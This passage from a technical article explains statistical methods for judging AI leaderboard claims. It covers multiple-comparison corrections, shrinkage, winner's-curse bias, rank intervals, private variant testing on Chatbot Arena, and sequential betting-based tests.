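Clinical trials avoid the puzzle by naming the main comparison in advance. But if there are several main comparisons, they still need correction, even when they were planned. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, gives the example of a treatment that could be approved on any one of five outcomes. Without correction, a useless treatment would succeed about 23% of the time.

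A workable rule for leaderboards is to include in the family every comparison that could have become the claim. If a developer would have announced a win over any of eight rivals, the family has eight comparisons, even if the announcement mentions only one rival; it has one comparison only if the developer named that rival beforehand. Frane describes such decisions as somewhat subjective but not completely arbitrary, like the choice of sample size. The rule is harder to apply to a live benchmark because every new month and model adds comparisons to the family.

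### The case against correcting

Some researchers think that nobody should correct for multiple comparisons. The epidemiologist Rothman made the best-known version of this argument in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). A correct null hypothesis has a 5% chance of being rejected whether the researcher runs one test or a billion, and stricter tests miss more real differences. In Rothman's view, routine correction guards against a "universal null hypothesis" that no working scientist believes, namely that chance explains everything in the data. Rothman would rather follow up a lead that turns out to be wrong than miss an important finding.

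*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that the meaning of a result should not depend on how many other tests someone ran. This objection has some force on a leaderboard, where under Bonferroni a significant gap between models A and B can stop being significant when a third developer submits a model.

Rothman is right about the single test, but the tests readers see are the significant ones that developers announce, and the share of false positives among those can be far above 5%. Frane also answers the point about the universal null. Bonferroni and Holm still control the family-wise error rate when only some of the models are equal. Without a correction, two truly equal pairs are enough to nearly double that rate.

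Uncorrected tests are unsafe even if no two models are exactly equal. If the true gap between two models is half a point and the window has 349 problems, the paired standard error is about 2.7 points and the test will be significant about 5% of the time. In 29% of those significant results, the weaker model will appear better. The reported gap in all of them will be at least 5.2 points, about ten times the true value.

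The complaint that correction causes missed differences is stronger. With nine models and a Bonferroni correction over 36 pairs, the gap needed for significance rises from 5.2 points to 8.6 on 349 problems, and from 15.5 points to 25 on 40 problems. Frane's answer is to collect a larger sample, and only about twice as many questions would restore 80% power for a given gap. But evaluators of live benchmarks often can't get that many, because too few problems have appeared since the newest model's training cutoff.

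How much correction is sensible therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, consider Bonferroni justified only if real effects are rare and false positives do far more harm than missed effects. But they also call making no formal correction very misleading in exploratory searches.

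Pawitan and Sjölander recount how geneticists spent years pursuing links between single genes and diseases, few of which held up. When studies began to test millions of genetic variants at once, geneticists accepted a significance threshold of 0.00000005, even though it meant missing real effects, because they had wasted so much work on false ones.

### Shrinking the estimates

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, propose using a hierarchical model to change the estimates themselves. Applied to a leaderboard, it treats the AI models' true abilities as draws from a common distribution and pulls each score towards the average. A Bonferroni correction instead widens the interval around each gap between scores and leaves the gap unchanged.

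Let σ be the standard error of one model's score, and τ the standard deviation of true ability across models. In the simplest version, the estimated gap between two models is

estimated gap = observed gap × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The uncertainty also shrinks, but by less, so the ratio of the gap to its standard error is multiplied by √( τ² / (τ² + σ²) ). Almost nothing changes if the models really differ a lot, because τ is large, but most of the apparent differences disappear if the models are nearly equal and τ is small.

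In the four-model example, the variance of a gap between two scores is 4, so σ² is half that, or 2. The four scores have a variance of about 15.3, which leaves 13.3 for τ². Every gap then shrinks by 13%. The gap between A and B falls from 4.0 points to 3.5, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 7.1. Four of the six pairs still have intervals that exclude zero, the same four that pass under Benjamini–Hochberg. If τ were only 1 point, the gap between A and B would shrink to 1.3 points. The intervals above are somewhat too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty in τ, which four models are too few to estimate well.

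Gelman and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data for eight schools, where the true differences were small compared with the noise. Uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences pointed in the right direction. With the hierarchical model, the figures were 5% and 89%. They also compared the average mathematics scores of all US states, pair by pair, much as a leaderboard compares AI models. The states differ a great deal, and the hierarchical model supported more confident claims about them than a false discovery rate correction did.

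The method assumes a common distribution, which means that before seeing the scores, the analyst should have no reason to expect one model to be better than another. A leaderboard that mixes small free models with the newest commercial ones breaks this assumption, and the hierarchical model would pull an outstanding new system's score down towards those of older systems. When there are prior reasons to expect such differences, Gelman and colleagues recommend adding that information to the hierarchical model. For a leaderboard, the analyst could add each system's size and release date, so that its score moves towards what one would expect of similar systems.

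The approach also accounts only for the comparisons the analyst includes. The blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) states that the assumed distribution and the model of the data must both be correct. Gelman admitted in *In one of life’s horrible ironies* (2014) to spending a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons after all, and pointed to later work with Eric Loken on how they cause trouble even when nobody has searched the data for a favorable result. If an evaluator tries several windows and fits the hierarchical model only to the most favorable one, shrinkage cannot account for the windows left out.

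### Which approach fits which leaderboard

A table of scores with an interval for each model needs no correction as long as nobody draws conclusions about particular pairs. Savitz and Olshan (1998) make this distinction in the title of their reply to a critic, *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*. This is a weak defense for a leaderboard, because ranking the models encourages readers to compare pairs themselves.

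An operator who wants to state which models differ should use Holm's procedure over all pairs, with paired and clustered standard errors. Tukey's test is exact only if every model answers every question and the errors are independent and equally variable. Two versions of the same model usually disagree on fewer questions than two unrelated models do, so the gap between their scores is less noisy, and Tukey's single limit for all pairs fits neither case well. Holm's procedure avoids this problem because it uses each pair's own p-value.

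Benjamini–Hochberg suits a developer who is screening many internal variants and will retest the promising ones on new items. It is a poor basis for a public claim about two close rivals, because adding a few weak models to the table can make the difference between the rivals count as statistically significant.

The hierarchical model is most useful for comparing many AI models on few items, when the size of the gaps matters more than a verdict on each one. Live benchmarks often meet these conditions. Gelman and colleagues suggest adding scores from other years to their comparison of states, and an evaluator could similarly add earlier windows when the recent one is short. But those windows may include problems from before a model's training cutoff, and contaminated scores would then raise the estimate for the clean window.

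## Claiming that one model is the best

An evaluator who claims that "A beats B" can name both models before seeing any scores, but one who claims that "A is first" picks A by sorting the scores. Sorting selects for luck as well as ability, so A may have come top because it is good, because the questions in the window happened to suit it, or both.

The usual 95% interval around A's score assumes that someone chose A in advance. Any one score has a 2.5% chance of being more than 1.96 standard errors too high. If ten models are equally good and their noise is independent, the chance that none of the ten scores is that far too high is 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. So the interval around the top score misses the true level 22% of the time instead of 5%, almost always because the score is too high.

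### How much luck the top score contains

Suppose K models share a true score μ, and each observed score has a standard error of σ. The observed score of model j is μ + σZⱼ, where Zⱼ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The highest of the K scores is on average

μ + σ × c(K)

where c(K) is the expected value of the largest of K such draws. The selection effect, the upward bias of a score that someone reports because it was the highest of several, is therefore σ × c(K). For ten models, c(K) is 1.54. On 200 items at 50% accuracy, σ is 3.5 points, so the top score is on average 5.4 points too high.

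That figure assumes independent noise, but models on a leaderboard usually answer the same items, and luck that they all share has no influence on which one wins. Let r be the correlation between two models' noise. Each model's noise then consists of a shared part with variance rσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − r)σ². Only the individual part affects the selection, so the bias becomes

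σ × √(1 − r) × c(K)

With r = 0.5, which is a realistic correlation, the 5.4 points fall to 3.8. The paired standard error of a gap is σ√(2(1 − r)), which equals σ when r is 0.5, so Wang's rule of thumb that the paired standard error is about σ implies an r of about 0.5. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, also estimated 0.50 for models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models.

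| Equally good models | c(K) | Bias on 200 items, independent noise | Bias on 200 items, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.0 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |

Luck inflates the winner's score most, on average, when all the models are equally good, because the luckiest model then wins. When some models are clearly weaker, the luckiest model is often not the winner, so the winner's score tends to be less inflated. The relevant count is therefore the number of models with a realistic chance of coming first.

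Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the bias on real leaderboards with a bootstrap, a method that simulates new tests by redrawing questions from the existing one. For SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks, they drew about 270 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the entries on them. They measured how far the winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled the average down because scores on the full test are less noisy.

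They drew fewer than 500 tasks because of near-ties. Small gaps between the leaders are partly luck, but a full-sized redraw reproduces them as if they were real, which makes the contest look less close than it was. Those gaps matter less in smaller, noisier draws.

Two entries shared first place with 79.2%, and the estimated bias was 0.9 points. Other ways of redrawing the tasks gave estimates of 1.1 to 1.2 points. At r = 0.5, the formula above gives about 3.5 points if all 173 entries are equally good, but 1.1 points for three equal leaders. The three-leader case fits the bootstrap, in which one of three entries took first place in 86% of the draws.

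A bias of 0.9 points matters because the leads that developers announce are also small. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of the 13 increases were smaller than the estimated bias.

The bias depends heavily on the number of tasks. On LiveBench, Xu and colleagues estimated a bias of 0.1 points for all 318 tasks, 1.1 points for the 128 coding tasks and 3.9 points for the 50 instruction-following tasks. Halving the bias requires about four times as many tasks.

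The correction was tested by splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half at random, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it again on the other. The winner's score was on average 2.4 points too high before the correction and 0.7 points off after it. The correction therefore removes most of the bias, but it doesn't address contamination or selective reporting. On a live benchmark, a simpler remedy is to score the winner again on next month's questions, which played no part in choosing it.

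### Which models could be the best

The claim that model A is better than every rival needs less correction for multiple comparisons than one might expect. A has to beat all of them, so each additional rival makes the claim harder to establish instead of adding another chance of a false positive.

If the scores are equally noisy, comparing the top model with the runner-up at the ordinary 0.05 level is enough. When two equal models are far ahead of the rest, one of them will pass this test by luck 5% of the time. With three equal leaders this happens about 1% of the time, and with ten about 0.1%, because the second-highest of ten equal scores is nearly always close behind the highest.

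Few leaderboard claims would pass even this test. Yang and Chen examined 394 score gaps between neighboring models from different providers on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using results on 28,659 questions. Only three gaps were statistically significant, even without correction for multiple comparisons, and the median gap was 0.17 standard errors.

When there is no clear winner, a reader may still want to know which models remain in contention. Multiple comparisons with the best is a procedure that answers this with a list of plausible winners. With a bootstrap, it works as follows:

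1. Take one model, say B, and suppose that it is the best. Divide each rival's lead over B by the paired standard error of that lead, and note the largest result.
2. Redraw the questions many times, keeping all the models' answers to a question together. In each redraw, subtract the leads observed in the real data, as if every rival were exactly level with B, and note the largest lead that remains.
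3. Take the 95th percentile of these largest leads as the limit. Luck alone would rarely put any rival further ahead of a model that was equally good.
4. Keep B on the list if the largest lead in the real data is within the limit, and otherwise remove it. Repeat the procedure for every model.

The list leaves out the true best model only if that model fails its own test, which has a 5% chance. The evaluator therefore has to correct each test only for the K − 1 comparisons with other models, not for all K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

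In the four-model example from the previous section, A, B, C and D scored 60.0%, 56.0%, 54.9% and 50.5%, and each gap had a standard error of 2 points. With three rivals, the limit is 2.06 standard errors, or 4.1 points. B trails A by 4.0 points and stays on the list, but C and D trail by more than the limit and drop out. A leads B by 2.0 standard errors, just enough to pass the runner-up test, which requires 1.96. A's lead over B is close to both thresholds, so it only weakly supports calling A the best.

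*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) applied the procedure to simulated data based on six tasks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. When the simulation redrew the questions, the model with the highest score was the true best only 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The lists of plausible winners contained the true best at least 95% of the time, but they held 8 to 35 models.

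These figures don't show how much worse a wrong choice would be. If 35 models are within half a point of each other, a reader who picks the wrong one still gets a model that is almost as good as the best. But a long list can also mean that the test had too few questions to rule out much weaker models.

### Intervals for ranks

A rank interval gives the range of places a model could plausibly hold. One way to build it is to test every pair of models with Holm's procedure. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. Because Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, all the intervals are correct at the same time at least 95% of the time.

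In the four-model example, A beats C and D under Holm's procedure, and B beats D. The rank intervals are therefore 1–2 for A, 1–3 for B, 2–4 for C and 3–4 for D. These intervals are easier to read than six pairwise results, and they avoid ties that seem to contradict each other.

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) compares these intervals with a version that replaces Holm's thresholds with a bootstrap of the largest standardized gap. It also extends rank sets to cases where evaluators check results repeatedly. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) adapted the tests behind such intervals to study differences between MMLU subjects, and found that rankings varied substantially across them. An interval that treats the choice of subjects as fixed does not account for this variation.

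Xu and colleagues instead built their intervals from the ranks each model took in the redrawn tests. On SWE-bench Verified, both leaders' 80% intervals ran from 1 to 6. They then grouped neighboring models whose intervals share at least one rank, which put 13 of the 173 entries in the top group. With 95% intervals, the group grew to 24. These intervals apply to one model at a time, so unlike the Holm version, they don't guarantee that the whole table is right.

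### The best of several models against one rival

Sometimes a developer has several candidates and only wants to know whether the best one beats a particular rival, such as last year's leader. This claim does need a correction, because one candidate with a lucky score is enough to produce a false positive. If nine candidates are exactly as good as the rival, and all ten scores are independent and equally noisy, the top-scoring candidate has about a 23% chance of passing an uncorrected one-sided test at the 0.05 level.

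The econometrician Halbert White devised a test, the reality check, for researchers who try many forecasting methods on the same data. Its null hypothesis is that none of the candidates beats the rival. The test statistic is the largest average paired difference between a candidate and the rival. The analyst redraws the items many times. For each redraw, the analyst subtracts each candidate's observed average difference from its redrawn average and records the largest result. The p-value is the share of redraws in which this result is at least as large as the observed lead. In the example with nine candidates, the lead needed for significance rises from 1.64 standard errors to about 2.4.

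The reality check needs the scores of every candidate, including the ones that the developer discarded. An outsider usually sees only the winner. Yang and Chen therefore turned the question around and asked how many hidden candidates a published lead could withstand. If each score has a standard error of 1 and the candidates' noise has correlation ρ, the probability that the best of k candidates leads an equally good rival by more than m is

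1 − E[ Φ( (m − G) / √(1 − ρ) )ᵏ ]

G is the part of the lead that all the candidates share, such as the rival's bad luck, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a given G, the k-th power is the probability that every candidate stays below m. The formula averages this probability over G.

The number of candidates matters less the more alike they are, because near-copies of a model get the same questions right and wrong. In the paper's examples, 27 related candidates required the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

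The right correlation is hard to determine. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and scored them on the average of two tests, MMLU with 14,042 questions and GSM8K with 1,319. The versions' results had a correlation of about 0.9 across all the questions pooled, but their average scores had a correlation of only 0.46, because the smaller test contributed 91% of the noise and the versions agreed less on it. Redrawing whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions raised the correlation to 0.92. Any live benchmark that averages categories of unequal size has the same problem.

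The top model's lead, at 2.61 standard errors, was one of the three significant gaps. It would remain significant with up to 13 to 17 hidden candidates at the correlations that Yang and Chen tried, or up to 8 at a correlation of 0.56 once they allowed for errors in their other estimates. On the leaderboard's second version, a lead of 3.01 standard errors would remain significant with up to 27. The analysis contains no evidence that the developers of these models tested that many.

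### Leading on average and leading on most tasks

A model can have the highest average because it does very well on a few tasks. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, argues that readers take "state of the art" to mean more than this, and proposes three checks on any pair of models. Each uses the difference between the two models' scores on every task:

- The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across tasks. A value of 0.2 or less counts as a failure.
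- The win rate is the share of tasks on which the model with the higher average wins. The model fails at 60% or less.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would erase or reverse the lead. The model fails at 20% or less.

Suppose models A and B are compared on a benchmark with ten tasks. A wins one task by 13 points and three others by 1 point each, and B wins the remaining six by 1 point each. A is ahead by 1 point on average, with an effect size of 0.23, which just passes the effect size check. But A wins only 40% of the tasks and would be behind without its best task, so it fails the other two checks.

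Oh applied the checks to ten leaderboards, comparing up to 20 of the top models on each. In 52% of the 1,702 pairs, the model with the higher average failed at least one check. The rate was lower for language models, at 39% on a version of MMLU and 44% on LiveBench. Leaderboards for tabular data and time-series forecasting, where the rate reached 75%, raised the overall figure considerably. On the MMLU version, however, failures were most common among the top ten models, which are the ones developers make claims about.

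These checks treat the tasks as the units and measure whether the lead is broad, while a significance test based on the standard errors used so far accounts for chance in which questions were drawn. A model with a large and certain advantage in mathematics alone could fail all three checks. That would be a good reason to describe it as strong in mathematics, but it wouldn't make its higher average a false positive.

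Oh considers the objection that more tasks would solve the problem. On MMLU, the failure rates were about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57. This makes sense if the models have different strengths, because adding tasks of the same kinds doesn't change that. Oh also accepts that some users may need only the average, and recommends that authors report win rates and effect sizes alongside it.

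On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found that removing 0.003% of these votes could change the top model. The method looks for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, so removing the same number at random would rarely matter. Still, the result shows that the two leading models were close.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

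Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a live benchmark because users keep supplying new questions. It converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 400 points is expected to win ten votes against it for every one it loses.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had anonymously tested many model variants on the site before choosing which to release. It identified 27 variants that Meta tested before launching Llama 4. The paper's conference abstract adds that the model Meta made public after this testing took second place.

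Singh and colleagues argue that choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, and they prove that the expected maximum of two or more independent draws from the same distribution exceeds the distribution's mean. They also ran a simulation but report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

In its public reply, Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation in which identical submissions differed negligibly even after 50 variants. In the note, Arena objected that the critics' result depended entirely on the variance they had assumed, and that they had confused luck with real differences between variants. Arena also said that helping developers find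 their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which submits models to the site. LMArena (2026), as the company was then called, says it runs paid evaluations for AI developers.

A score based on n votes against opponents of similar strength has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical variants would therefore gain about 2.25 × 6.3 = 14 points by luck, close to Arena's figure and far below 100. But Arena's policy requires only 1,000 votes before it reports a result to the developer, which raises the standard error to 11 points and the gain to about 25.

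Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with an interval of about 20 points either side. Arena correctly replied that the 17-point gap was ordinary statistical noise, since its standard error is about 15 points. This does not answer the critics, however, because a developer can exploit that noise by choosing the higher score. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so even a small gain in points can move a model up several places.

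Real differences between variants can produce a much larger gain. Two versions of a bigger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of 38 points, or about 2.2 standard errors. After subtracting the noise, this gap would suggest that the true scores of such versions have a standard deviation of roughly 25 points, though two models are too few to estimate a spread reliably.

Let τ be that standard deviation and σ the standard error of one score. On average, the best of k variants scores c(k) × √(τ² + σ²) above the average variant. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this gain is real, and the rest is luck. A hierarchical model multiplies the gap between two scores by the same fraction. The table applies this fraction to 27 variants.

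| Votes per variant | Luck if all variants are identical | Luck if true scores vary by 25 points | Real gain if true scores vary by 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 points | 9 points | 46 points |
| 3,000 | 13 points | 3 points | 48 points |
| 10,000 | 7 points | 1 point | 49 points |

A total gain of around 50 points is therefore plausible, in line with the critics' lower figure, but most of it would come from finding a variant that voters truly prefer. Arena is right that such a gain is not a statistical error, because people who use the released model get the variant that received the score.

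The gain can still mislead in other ways. A developer that tests 27 variants may outrank one that submits a single model from a stronger range, so the ranking is weaker evidence of which developer makes better models. Voters may also prefer a variant for qualities that matter less elsewhere, such as a chatty style. In April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a statement in which Arena said that the Llama 4 model Meta had listed was customized for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version separately.

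Arena first responded to the paper by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison thought this missed the point. The rule stops a developer from advertising the score of an unreleased variant, but the developer can still release whichever variant scored highest.

Arena's stronger defense is that new votes remove the luck. This is true in the long run, but if the old votes still count, new votes only dilute it. If a model received 3,000 votes in testing and 2,000 after release, 60% of the luck would remain. Counting only votes cast after release would remove it immediately. Arena has restricted votes by date before. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

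In 2025, Arena planned that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the released model's score would be labelled "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes. The rule Arena introduced that September applies to any model that was first tested anonymously, but doesn't specify a number of votes. According to the policy in force in late October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, such a score is "preliminary" until the model has received "enough fresh votes". Developers may still test multiple variants, subject to capacity, and Arena shares the results with them privately. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants or their scores. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three variants at a time, and for permanent publication of every score.

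The number of variants matters at least as much on a live benchmark with a fixed set of questions in each window. On the 349 LiveCodeBench problems from September 2023 to May 2024, the best of 27 equally good variants with 50% accuracy would score about 1.5 points too high if their noise had a correlation of 0.92, and about 3.9 points too high if the correlation were 0.46. Because no new votes come in to reduce this error, it stays in the published score until someone tests the released model on later problems.

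## Checking results as they arrive

The operator of a live benchmark usually updates the ranking with each new batch of problems. Each check of the accumulating results is called a look. Suppose a developer compares its model A with a rival B after every update and announces that A is better as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. This is optional stopping, because the developer uses the results so far to decide when to stop and make a claim. The gap between the models may shrink as more problems arrive after the announcement.

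If a reader checks the gap between A and B once, on a date fixed beforehand, the chance of a false positive is still 5%, however often other people have checked. The chance is higher if the reader picks the date because the gap looked decisive.

### How fast the error grows

In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often two equally good treatments would differ significantly in at least one of several looks at the data. The middle column of the table gives the figures for equally spaced looks at one growing data set. These figures appear in course slides from the University of Washington (2023), in Ludbrook (2003), *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, and in the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. The right column applies to an evaluator who tests each month's items separately, so that no two looks share data.

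| Looks at the 0.05 level | False positive rate, one growing set of items | False positive rate, new items each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | nearly 100% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

The middle column rises more slowly because successive looks share most of their items. If the evaluator divides the gap by its standard error after m items and again after n, the correlation between the two results is √(m/n). For looks after 900 and 1,000 items, the correlation is 0.95, so the second look adds little risk. For looks after 10 and 10,000 items, it is 0.03, and the risk is almost the same as for two separate tests.

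The chance of a false positive keeps rising for as long as the evaluator keeps checking. If two models are equally good, the observed gap between them shrinks towards zero as items accumulate, but its standard error shrinks just as fast, so the ratio of the two keeps fluctuating. By the time the data set has grown a hundredfold, the old items have little influence on the ratio, which is in effect a new draw. An evaluation with no end date allows endlessly many such draws, and one of them will eventually pass any fixed threshold.

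Repeated testing inflates the false-positive rate somewhat less for pass/fail items than for continuous measurements. In Ludbrook's table, testing after every pair gives a rate of 10.7% for 20 pass/fail pairs and 22.7% for 100, compared with 24.8% and 37.4% for continuous measurements.

A leaderboard involves comparing many pairs of models, often repeatedly as results arrive. Khosravi and Huo, in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 items and built 95% rank intervals with Holm's procedure. With a single planned look, 3.3% of runs contained a false statement using an exact paired test and 3.6% using the usual approximation. With 200 looks, the figures rose to 30% and 51%. The problem occurs mostly when models are tied or nearly tied. When no two models were exactly equal but some gaps were only 0.4 points, the figures fell to 4.6% and 11.7%.

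### Planning the looks

Clinical trials have the same problem, because doctors want to stop a trial once one treatment is clearly better. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 analyzed their results while they were still running. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

Pocock's remedy is a stricter significance level at every look: 0.0158 for five looks, 0.0106 for ten and 0.0075 for twenty. These levels are less strict than Bonferroni's, which would be 0.005 for ten looks, because they account for the overlap in the data. In Pocock's example, a lymphoma trial, the difference between two drug combinations reached p < 0.05 at the fifth and last look, but not 0.0158. Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

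The stricter significance levels require a larger maximum sample. In an example from the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a trial needs 168 patients with one look and up to 220 with ten, although it will often stop before that. Stopping early also exaggerates the effect, even with these levels. In the chapter's simulation of ten looks, the true effect was 0.35, but the trials that reached significance estimated it at 0.53 on average. A benchmark claim made at the first significant look would overstate the gap for the same reason.

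Pocock's significance levels depend on a maximum number of looks. An operator could set one by planning twelve monthly looks for the coming year, but a live benchmark has no last update. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that no constant significance requirement can work for a test without an end date, although a changing one can come arbitrarily close to constant.

### Betting on each pair

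An anytime-valid method keeps its error guarantee however often anyone inspects the data and whenever the evaluation stops. Khosravi and Huo build one from imaginary bets. To test the claim that A is better than B, a gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction λ of it on each item:

- If only A solves the item, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ.
- If only B solves it, the wealth is multiplied by 1 − λ.
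- If both or neither solve it, the wealth stays the same.

If A is no better than B, every bet is fair or unfavorable, so the wealth cannot grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 1/a is then at most a, by Ville's inequality. For a = 0.05, the threshold is 20 units. If many gamblers placed these bets and each quit on reaching 20 units, their average final wealth could not exceed the one unit they started with. At most 5% of them could therefore reach 20, because a larger share would by itself push the average above one. The bound covers the whole history of the bets, so it holds however often anyone checks. Statisticians call a wealth process of this kind an e-process.

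With λ = 0.5, if A alone solves the first two disputed problems, the wealth goes from 1 to 1.5 and then to 2.25. If B alone solves the next, it falls to 1.125. In the 40-problem example from the first section, A alone solved seven problems and B alone solved three, so the wealth ends at 1.5⁷ × 0.5³ = 2.1, far below 20. If the same pattern continued for 160 problems, with 28 disputed problems going to A and 12 to B, the wealth would be 20.8 and the evaluator could declare A better.

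The best stake is roughly A's lead divided by the share of items on which the models disagree. Here that is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4, but nobody knows it in advance. Khosravi and Huo therefore average the wealth of five gamblers with different stakes.

| Stake per item | Wealth after 7 wins for A, 3 for B | After 28 and 12 | After 35 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
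| 12% | 1.5 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 16.4 | 32.9 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 20.8 | 44.4 |
| Average of the five | 1.6 | 9.3 | 18.0 |

The average would pass 20 after a little over 50 disputed problems, or just over 200 problems in all. An ordinary one-sided exact test would already be significant at 21 wins to 9 (p = 0.02), but that result would be valid only if the evaluator had planned to check the results just once, at that point.

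Stakes need to be small when two models are close. After 55 wins for A and 45 for B, a gambler who started with 1 unit and staked half its money on A each time would have about 0.0001 units left, even though A is ahead. In a simulation of six closely matched models, a fixed stake of 25% established 7 of the 15 true differences after 20,000 items, while the average of five gamblers established 14. Even the average may never separate two models that disagree on a quarter of the items if the true gap between them is below about 0.4 points.

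### From bets to ranks

A ranking needs a gambler for each direction of each pair, so three models need six gamblers. The method turns their wealth into ranks as follows:

1. List every possible ordering of the models, with ties allowed. There are 13 orderings of three models and 545,835 of eight.
2. For each ordering, find the gamblers whose claims would be false if that ordering were the true one, and average their wealth.
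3. Eliminate the ordering permanently if this average ever reaches 1/a.
4. Give each model a rank set, which contains every rank it holds in the surviving orderings.

An average of fair or unfavorable bets is also fair or unfavorable, even when all the gamblers bet on the same items. Ville's inequality therefore applies to the average for the true ordering, so that ordering has at most a 5% chance of ever being eliminated. As long as it has not been eliminated, every rank set contains the model's true rank.

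Suppose the gambler on "A beats B" has 85 units, the one on "A beats C" has 130, the one on "B beats C" has 5, and the three who bet the opposite way have almost nothing. If the true ordering were B, A, C, the false claims would be "A beats B", "C beats A" and "C beats B". The gamblers on those claims have an average wealth of about 85/3, or 28, so this ordering is ruled out. If A and B were tied ahead of C, "B beats A" would also be false, and the average would be about 85/4, or 21, so this ordering is ruled out too. The same calculation rules out every other ordering that does not put A alone in first place. Three orderings remain, with B and C behind A in either order or tied. A's rank set is therefore {1}, and B and C each have {2, 3}.

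A Bonferroni correction over the six claims would have required 120 units for each, and A's lead over B would not have passed. The orderings allow a lower threshold because some claims can't be false together unless others are also false.

In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks, the method made a false statement in 1.6% of runs. Checking every ordering becomes impractical beyond about eight models, so Khosravi and Huo also provide a shortcut. With 395 models, the shortcut's threshold is about 3.1 million units. Because the wealth behind a true claim grows exponentially, reaching that threshold takes only about five times as many items as reaching 20 units.

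### The cost in missed differences

Khosravi and Huo measured the loss of power on the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for 395 models. They revealed the questions in random order and calculated the share of true differences each method had established after a quarter of each test. On MMLU, where a quarter is about 3,500 questions, the betting method found 76% and Holm's procedure 77%. On TruthfulQA, where a quarter is about 200 questions, the betting method found 19% and Holm's procedure 35%.

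By the halfway point the betting method had caught up with Holm's procedure on all six tests. But these tests have a known number of questions, so the method can account for how few remain to change the order. That advantage grows towards the end of a test and doesn't exist in an open-ended stream. A clean window on a live benchmark is also more likely to hold 200 items than 3,500. An evaluator who will look only once should use Holm's procedure for its extra power.

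### Items that drift and models that arrive late

The guarantee requires either a fixed set of items in random order or independent items from a source that does not change. Live benchmarks release items in date order, and the items' difficulty and mix of topics can change. Harder items do not by themselves invalidate the guarantee, because every bet remains fair or unfavorable if A is no better than B on any new batch.

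The guarantee fails when the models' relative strengths vary between batches. Suppose A wins 28 of 40 disputed problems from spring's contests, and B wins 28 of the next 40, from autumn's. The models are tied over the whole period, but a gambler who bets half their money on A each time passes 20 units by the end of spring, and an evaluator using this method never withdraws a result. The evaluator can then conclude only that A was better on some batches, a weaker claim than most announcements make.

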